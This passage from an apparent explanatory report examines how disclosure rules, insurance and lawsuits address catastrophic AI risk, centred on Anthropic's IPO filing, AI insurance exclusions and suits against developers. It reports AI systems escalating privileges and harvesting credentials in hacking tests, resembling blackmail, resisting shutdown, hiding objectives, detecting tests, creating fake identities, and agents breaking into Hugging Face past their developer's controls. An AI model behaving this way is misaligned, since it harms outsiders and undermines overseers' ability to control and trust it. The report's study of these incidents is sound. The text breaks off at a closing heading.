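| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

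### Would the fines worry a board?

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, and 3 percent of a full year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion.

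California chose small fines deliberately. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, described its successor, SB 53, as focused on transparency instead. They stress that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. The law is less lenient than that sounds, because the fine is for breaking the disclosure rules and people harmed in a disaster could still sue the developer under ordinary law.

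Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless support California's choice. They think early reporting rules could prevent a shortage of data on AI like the one that held back cyber insurers, and help regulators and insurers learn which precautions work. But SB 53 may produce very little data, because it covers only deaths, catastrophes and serious deception. California might receive a handful of reports a year, or none, far fewer than the thousands of ordinary claims that insurers learn from.

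A small fine can also lead to larger costs. If California's attorney general showed that a developer had lied about its safety tests, the company could lose customers, and shareholders might have grounds for a securities suit. That threat is probably greatest for a company like Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful developer.

### Could Washington override the states?

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he asked for a federal law to replace many of them. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

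Some developers also want a single federal law. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) described it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. In November, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) listed a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027 among the concerns of Anthropic's investors. A new federal law might therefore be either stricter or weaker than the rules boards now have to prepare for.

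### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The statement includes a prospectus describing the company's business and risk factors. A majority of the directors must sign the filing. If the filing contains a material falsehood, investors can sue every director, including those who didn't sign. Directors can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care. Unlike plaintiffs under *Caremark*, these investors don't need to prove bad faith, so directors have a strong reason to read what the company says about its risks.

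Anthropic publicly filed for an IPO on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They total about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 words of risk factors for Meta when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

#### Existential risk and misalignment

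Anthropic tells investors that without proper safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It mentions misuse, weapons and highly autonomous systems. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) has the longest extracts. In one, Anthropic says its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. In another, it concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have bypassed them.

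The company treats misalignment as a separate danger. It warns that autonomous systems could take harmful actions on a large scale because their aims differ from what humans intended, their objectives were badly specified, or they try to preserve themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes a warning that its AI could "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways."

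Some of the warnings are much more specific. Anthropic's models now write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model used internally could undermine the safety research, put weaknesses into the company's systems or affect how it trains later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become worse at measuring how well aligned they are.

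In a September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that its main safety test may be unreliable, which few companies do. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and Anthropic called this a significant limitation on its ability to judge their safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The company said that some abilities might be discovered only after a released model had caused a serious incident.

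#### Past incidents

Anthropic at least partly avoids Unisys's mistake of describing a known attack as only a possibility. It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator. It then collected more passwords and keys, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic also says that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

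Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models in the four incidents pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. Even if that is true, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can harm outsiders while pursuing the goal it was given, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

#### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as routine. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

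The wording supports him. The main passage begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", so Anthropic reports that people are worried without saying whether it agrees with them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much clearer, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. An investor would surely want to know whether the board shares that estimate.

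On the other hand, a company that wanted to hide the danger would be unlikely to tell investors that its models may conceal their objectives. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company, because investors who were warned of a danger find it harder to claim they were misled about it. The company therefore has a reason to list every danger and no reason to say which ones are likely, so the list can alarm investors without informing them.

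Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a more useful disclosure because it makes specific claims about misalignment that a director or an outside expert can dispute, unlike a warning that something bad "could" happen. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". If a model did have this kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. The report argues for each claim and has a section on ways the argument could be wrong.

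Investors also can't see how much the company spends on preventing these harms. The September draft described safety work as resource-intensive but gave no figure. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic had separately said that safety work got about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July.

#### Losses to investors and losses to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He argues that the prospectus describes harms only as potential costs to Anthropic and omits the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. Anthropic even lists its own candor as a risk, because people who sue the company might use its public statements about AI against it.

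Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reports describe its efforts rather than the results, and he proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to go with the prospectus.

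Most of his examples, which he draws from a register of AI harms that he runs, are ordinary AI risks, such as doctors who lose skills because they rely on software, and a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused people in the Netherlands. But his argument is stronger for catastrophes. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the company can usually pay for the damage, so its investors have a reason to care. If a model helped to start a pandemic, nearly all of the harm would fall on people who aren't shareholders.

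#### SpaceX, OpenAI and the sale

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 with about 38 pages of risk factors, even though it also has a rocket business. Page counts are a crude measure, but Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to give warnings this extreme when going public, which implies that SpaceX's were milder.

OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, Ortutay reports, so it hasn't had to publish a prospectus. As a result, OpenAI, whose agents carried out the largest known attack, owes ordinary investors the least disclosure. When its lawyers write its risk factors, they will have Anthropic's to consult. If they leave out something Anthropic included, they will need a good reason, because investors could later ask why.

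The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 but sold them for $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made this the largest initial public offering on record. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading was due to begin the next day. Declaring a registration effective doesn't mean the SEC considers the company safe or its shares a good investment. The sale closed on November 20, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it covered 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

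Investors may have thought a catastrophe very unlikely. They may also have reasoned that they could lose only what they paid, but might multiply their money if the company succeeded. Either way, Anthropic must now follow the SEC's cyber rules, and its share price can fall after an incident. It has also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. If its directors believe that, they have a financial reason to care about safety at other developers, such as OpenAI.

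### Companies that use AI

The state safety laws put these duties on developers. A bank or retailer that uses AI agents doesn't have to publish a framework or report a critical safety incident, so information about risks at deployers comes mainly from disclosures required by securities law.

The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their filings in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. The most common risk, mentioned by 38 percent, was damage to the company's reputation, for instance from a failed AI project or a chatbot that serves customers badly. Twenty percent mentioned cybersecurity. Companies also mentioned new regulations, privacy and copyright.

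Nearly all of these are ordinary AI risks. Misaligned agents weren't among the main categories, although the count predates the incidents of 2026. A company that lets an agent make payments or change its software could reasonably warn that the agent might act in ways nobody intended. If such warnings become common in the annual reports due in early 2027, it will be a sign that deployers' lawyers are taking the incidents into account.

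The share of companies that list AI as a risk factor rose from 12 to 72 percent, but this is limited evidence that their directors are paying attention to AI. Although the rise looks like the jump in boards' attention to cybersecurity after the Target breach, a risk factor isn't one of the four signs that a risk has reached the board. Lawyers read one another's filings, and a company can copy a paragraph about AI without any director discussing it.

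#### The SEC and AI

The SEC has no AI equivalent of Item 106, the rule that makes companies describe how their boards oversee cyber risk. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies say what they mean by AI, describe any mechanisms their boards have for overseeing it and, if the effects are material, explain how they use it. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose whatever is material, and that the SEC shouldn't write a new rule for every new technology.

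The SEC has brought several cases about AI, but they concern companies that exaggerated. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. Such cases discourage companies from boasting about AI but do little to make them reveal that their AI is dangerous.

### Why near misses go unreported

The SEC's four-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents applies only to those that are material to investors. That test works fairly well when ransomware shuts down a factory, because investors bear much of the loss, but it works badly for a near miss at an AI developer.

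Suppose AI agents escape from a test at a developer worth $1.5 trillion and take over part of its network. Staff regain control within a day, no outsider is affected, and the cleanup costs $5 million. But the engineers conclude that the same failure in a slightly more capable model could cause a disaster. They estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of this in the coming year, with $20 trillion of damage.

When an event is uncertain, companies weigh its probability against its size. The expected damage to the world is $20 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the $1.5 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $1.5 billion, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. That is about 8 cents on an $83 share, and a share price can easily move that much in a few minutes. The company's lawyers could honestly decide that the incident isn't material.

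An AI company might decide that it has to disclose a near miss if it expected customers or regulators to react strongly. But they can react only if they find out about it. A near miss that stays secret may cost investors nothing, which makes it easier to argue that the company doesn't need to disclose it.

The SEC's rule is also limited to incidents that endanger a company's own systems or data, so a developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's computers may have nothing to report under it.

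#### Do the safety laws close the gap?

The state laws avoid the problem in principle, because they address danger to the public rather than losses to investors. But California's definition of an incident would probably have excluded several of the events of 2026. The fake identities that Claude Mythos 5 created in the British test were meant to deceive an outsider, and the law covers only deception of the developer. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies during earlier tests, nobody was injured, so those incidents probably would not have counted either.

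The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test wasn't designed to provoke disobedience, so the exception for tests might not apply. A regulator could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown that a catastrophe was more likely than people had thought. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents hadn't deceived anyone by not mentioning what they were doing.

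Europe's code fits this attack better because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, and most of the attackers were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

A reporting deadline of 15 days, or even 72 hours, also has no effect until the company recognizes that it has an incident to report, which OpenAI was slow to do.

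Incident reports go to officials, so even when they arrive on time, other companies' boards learn little from them. From 2027 California must publish an annual summary of the incidents developers report, but by law the summary must combine the information and leave out names. A director who reads it may learn that a model deceived its developer, but not which developer or whether their own company uses the same model.

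## Will insurers price catastrophic AI risk or refuse it?

An insurer can ask a company about a danger before anything has gone wrong, and refuse cover if the answers are bad. That could make insurers useful for risks like misalignment, where near misses often stay private. So far, though, large insurers have mostly been preparing to exclude AI from their policies.

### The new exclusions

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies often paid for losses involving AI because they didn't mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" to the silent cover insurers once gave for cyberattacks, and thinks insurers are ending silent AI cover faster than they ended the cyber version.

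Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. It defines this as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code, which would include every leading language model. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three exclusions for liability insurance, which pays when a company harms outsiders:

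- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

An insurer that adds the CG 40 48 exclusion to a policy no longer covers defamation by a chatbot, an ordinary AI risk, but may still have to pay if an AI agent causes a death. The CG 40 47 exclusion removes cover for deaths, injuries and property damage, the harms that California uses to define a catastrophe.

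More than 60 insurance groups asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The regulators approved over 80 percent of the requests from large insurers such as Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer adds it to a policy. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. An insurance lawyer interviewed by Jergler expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, but said nobody would know how widely until companies renewed their policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, by Rosanes, cites an insurance marketplace's count that 2,369 of 4,078 state-level filings were in force by the end of July. An insurer that files in 40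 states presumably appears in that count 40 times.

AI exclusions can be very broad. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone might remove a company's cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

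AI agents make policies even harder to word. Verisk confirmed on July 10 that it was working on exclusions for agents, six days before Hugging Face announced its break-in. Cyber insurance may not cover the excluded losses. A cyber policy that covers harm done by a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, may not pay when the company's own agent does the damage. Cyber insurers had begun to adapt their policies by late August, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

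### The specialist market

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured how well models perform. It agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse. Armilla covers losses from AI mistakes up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million, but only for customers that pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. AIUC's audits and tests are much closer to what the US government once hoped cyber insurers would do than the short questionnaires those insurers used.

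*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed map of the market. It compares 55 threats, including false answers, deepfake fraud and rogue agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people judged the insurer's position from public material.

| Insurer's public position | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
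|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Might cover it silently | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No clear position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The last column probably overstates how much cover the market offers. Leung and colleagues relied heavily on marketing material and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, even though the policy might be narrower. They call their figure for explicit cover an upper bound. They also counted the ISO exclusions as removing cover for only three threats, though they acknowledge the wording could apply to many more.

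The coding weights every pair equally. A start-up's new policy counts as much as the standard cyber policy that thousands of companies hold, and a product that pays up to $25 million counts as much as one that would pay billions. The results therefore show which AI dangers insurers are willing to name, but not how much of the harm they would pay for.

Leung and colleagues found no insurance product designed to absorb the combined losses when one widely used model fails and harms many policyholders at once.

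### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers judge whether they can cover a risk by nine standard criteria, which the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI and rated it worst on three: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much customers know about the risk that insurers don't. The association calls these ratings subjective. (CSIS's summary at one point lists the frequency of losses instead of the average loss, but the Geneva Association expects claims to become frequent enough in the medium term.)

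The largest possible loss is a problem because insurance depends on customers having accidents at different times. An insurer of 10,000 houses spread across a country can expect a fairly steady number of fires each year, but an insurer of 10,000 companies that all use the same AI model might have few claims for years and then thousands in a week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of companies' AI systems depend on models from three developers.

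The average loss is hard to estimate because the few known cases vary so much. CSIS's examples range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misled a customer to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer uses or how closely anyone supervises them. The customers most eager to buy may be the worst risks. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people involved in buying insurance for their companies, those whose companies had suffered severe AI failures wanted cover more than the others did.

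Most of this concerns ordinary risks, such as copyright claims and false answers. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think the worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialist market to grow as the cyber market did. They may well be right about ordinary risks, but the cyber market grew partly by excluding the worst attacks, so its growth gives little reason to expect insurers to cover an AI catastrophe.

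### What cover do the developers have?

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright case, which involved no deaths or property damage. Kevin Kalinich, who works on AI risks at Aon, has said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that provide AI models.

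OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into insuring themselves through captives. A captive is an insurer owned by its only customer. It can set money aside for a bad year and pass some of the risk to outside insurers, but the developer still pays for the rest of its accident losses. A captive's managers also work for the company whose safety they would have to judge.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months. If a logistics company pays OpenAI $2 million a year and an agent built on OpenAI's model does $200 million of damage to the company's business, OpenAI would owe at most $2 million. As an exception, developers often promise to cover copyright and similar claims, but these are ordinary risks.

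Such a contract doesn't bind outsiders, who would be most of the victims in a catastrophe. Hugging Face, for instance, had no contract with OpenAI when the agents broke in. It has since asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen other organizations' defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its analysis. No contract caps an outsider's claim against a developer, but the developer can't pay more than it has.

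### The loss that no company pays for

A company that can't pay the full damages it might owe is judgment-proof, and so has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that one of its models causes a $1 trillion accident. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million a year, which is 0.1 percent of the $100 billion it can pay.

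Now suppose the developer could eliminate the danger by spending $300 million a year. Society would gain $1 billion a year, but the developer would save only $100 million, so a board that cared only about the company's money would reject the precaution.

A developer's shares would collapse after an accident like this one, and victims could collect only from what was left. That applies even to Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November.

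Insurance could help if an insurer took on a large share of the loss and made the developer take precautions. The table shows how much each party would lose on average each year from the same 0.1 percent risk.

| Who bears the loss | Most they could lose | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with AIUC's highest limit | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Insurers providing OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | $300,000 |
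| The developer, if uninsured | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Society | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

An insurer that collects a premium of $50,000 a year can't afford to study a leading developer's safety work in any depth. It might study that work anyway because it is also worried about ordinary claims, but its inspectors would then concentrate on the causes of those claims.

### Could insurers make developers safer?

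Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers set prices crudely and did little to improve safety, and they expect the same of AI insurers. They favor direct regulation, including rules that require companies to report incidents.

Trout agrees that the market won't make developers safer by itself, but thinks the right law could change that. He wants the law to require developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, up to very large amounts. Ideally they would all buy it from a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would bar developers from using a pure captive instead. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit if developers had to buy insurance, though he says the company didn't fund his paper.

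Trout argues that companies already have a reason to avoid harming their customers, who can switch to a competitor, but that this gives them less reason to prevent catastrophes, which mostly harm people who never chose the product. He also thinks that competition for customers and founders' overconfidence lead developers to take too little care, and that an insurer with a lot of money at stake would see the danger more clearly.

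A mutual would avoid some of the problems that held back cyber insurers. It would have only a handful of customers, so it could inspect each one, and they could not switch to a more lenient insurer. Since every member would help pay for another member's disaster, each would want the others to be careful. The mutual could also fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone because its rivals would benefit too.

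#### The nuclear precedent

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, modeled on the system for nuclear power. Private insurers in the 1950s would not fully cover the new reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today a plant's owner must buy about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute. The act caps the industry's total payment at about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

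Nuclear operators have a specialized mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they founded in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its engineers inspect the plants, but it insures only the owners' property and lost income, while a pool of ordinary insurers provides the liability cover. A utility wants to protect a reactor worth billions of dollars even if it doesn't care about harm to its neighbors, but a developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen might not lose any equipment. A federal regulator also inspects every plant, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to its insurers.

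CSIS also objects to copying the nuclear system, because the United States has about a hundred reactors at known sites under one federal agency, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. That is a good reason not to copy it for deployers, but it matters less for developers of the most capable models, who are fewer than reactor owners and just as easy to identify. So few companies, however, can't spread a loss very far. If five developers each promised $20 billion, they could pay for only a tenth of a $1 trillion accident.

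#### What would the insurer look at?

The harder problem for a mutual would be telling which developers were being careful. It would have no past catastrophes to learn from, and data on ordinary claims would be little help in predicting them. Trout and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, propose that insurers base prices on tests of how AI systems perform. But models can sometimes detect a test, as Anthropic warned investors, so an insurer that relied on tests could give a discount to a developer whose models were merely good at detecting them.

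Outside inspectors might help. Connecticut plans to license up to five private organizations to verify AI systems, starting in July 2027. CSIS supports the idea, though its analysis received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. A mutual has a similar weakness, since the developers it inspects would also own it.

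Trout makes a good case that a mutual would want to prevent catastrophes, but a weaker one that it would know how. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a very different kind of insurance market, so it doesn't show that his mutual would fail. But both proposals need a new law, and legislators willing to make developers buy tens of billions of dollars of cover could probably also require specific precautions. Trout's best reply is that an insurer can change its prices and conditions as the technology changes, while a legislature may take years to change a law.

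### Punitive damages and a government backstop

Weil has proposed another way to deal with judgment-proof developers. If a developer's model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took, making it pay for that risk while it is still solvent.

In the example above, the developer does not bear $900 million of society's expected yearly loss. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a small accident. If a court added $9 billion in punitive damages each time, the developer would expect to pay an extra $900 million a year, and the $300 million precaution would be well worth its cost.

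The calculation depends on knowing the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance were 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the right amount would be $900 million instead of $9 billion, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The approach also does nothing about a danger that doesn't cause a smaller accident first.

The argument for a government backstop is that private insurers can't pay for the largest disasters. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism and some construction projects stalled, until Congress agreed in 2002 to share the losses. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could shrink the economy by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage.

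One proposal outlines a system with about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry-funded pool worth tens of billions of dollars, with the government behind both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. It argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened.

A badly designed government backstop could make developers less careful. Suppose the government paid for everything above $30 billion and the law freed the developer from paying more, much as Price-Anderson does for reactor owners. The developer's expected loss would fall from $100 million a year to at most $30 million. Victims would be much more likely to get their money, but the developer would have even less reason to prevent the accident. The government could correct this by charging developers for the guarantee, but it would then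 have to price the risk that insurers can't.

### What boards notice when cover disappears

A new exclusion could surprise a company that uses AI. More than 60 percent of the medium and large companies in the Geneva Association's survey believed their insurance already covered generative AI. If the company's insurer adds an exclusion at the next renewal, the finance chief has a good reason to tell the board.

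But an exclusion doesn't give directors anything specific to do. When cyber insurers panicked over ransomware, they told companies to adopt multi-factor authentication or risk losing their cover. An insurer that excludes AI doesn't need to ask how a company supervises its AI agents, because it no longer expects to pay for the harm they cause. The board may learn that its insurance has a gap without learning anything about the risk. A company that buys a specialist AI policy will have to answer more questions, mostly about ordinary failures.

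CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. That may be true of a small supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance, but AI developers keep building more capable models with insurance for only a tiny part of what they might owe. Their boards have little to lose if insurers withdraw, since almost all of the cost of a catastrophe is already uninsured.

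Directors would take more notice if they lost their own insurance, because Delaware law generally bars the company from paying to settle a derivative suit against them. Directors' and officers' insurance often doesn't mention AI, so it may still cover a derivative suit over AI, but Leung and colleagues report that aggressive exclusions are emerging. The broadest they found was W. R. Berkley's, which they coded as excluding 39 of the 55 threats. It applies to several kinds of insurance, including directors' and officers'. Shareholders could hardly accuse directors of failing to oversee the company's AI without alleging that the company used AI, so Berkley's wording would probably exclude such a suit.

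Other exclusions would change much less. Insurers also worry about companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, but Leung and colleagues point out that these policies already exclude deliberate lies.

If exclusions like Berkley's became common, directors could in principle have to settle such suits with their own money. That would give them a strong reason to ask what the company's models were doing, or to leave the board. But since 2022, Delaware has allowed companies to insure their directors through a captive, an insurer that the company itself owns, so a rich developer could replace the missing cover without an outside underwriter asking about its safety.

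## Can courts hold AI companies and their directors to account for misalignment?

Directors' insurance matters only when someone sues the directors, and nobody appears to have sued any over misalignment. The main lawsuits of autumn 2026 are against AI companies. In three of them, all filed in San Francisco's state court, the plaintiffs want a judge to restrain developers whose models have acted in ways nobody intended. None of the three seems to have reached a ruling by early December.

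### Two suits by nonprofits

#### LASST against OpenAI

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the company was doing nothing because of "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

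LASST's case combines two California laws. The state's computer crime law forbids people and companies to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause such access. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue a business for breaking almost any other law. It doesn't let them collect damages, so LASST asks for an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without permission, either directly or through its agents.

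A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must also have suffered a loss itself. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. That loss seems small, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

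OpenAI's most natural defense would be that its agents did the hacking on their own. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law may not apply here, because it covers harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. Even if it does apply, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can reply that nobody there knew about the attack until it was over. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI already knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

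OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit", according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm its rogue systems caused.

#### Public Citizen and others against five developers

On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Whitmer is one of the nonprofits' lawyers. The nonprofits too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and on the resources they say they diverted from other work.

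The nonprofits name five practices that they consider unlawful, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental work;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
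- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the developers. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, filed two days before the suit, in which Anthropic says the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Less than three weeks before the suit, Anthropic had warned investors that people might use its candor against it in court.

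These statements are good evidence that the danger is real, but the nonprofits also have to show that the developers are breaking the law. Hacking is already a crime, but no California statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, and SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, mostly requires disclosure. The nonprofits can try to get around this because the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are merely unfair, and they also argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance. However, California judges can refuse to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle a complex policy question that belongs to the legislature, and whether to halt an industry is a very clear example of such a question.

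Meta declined to comment on the suit. No defendant had filed a response by November 13.

### California against OpenAI

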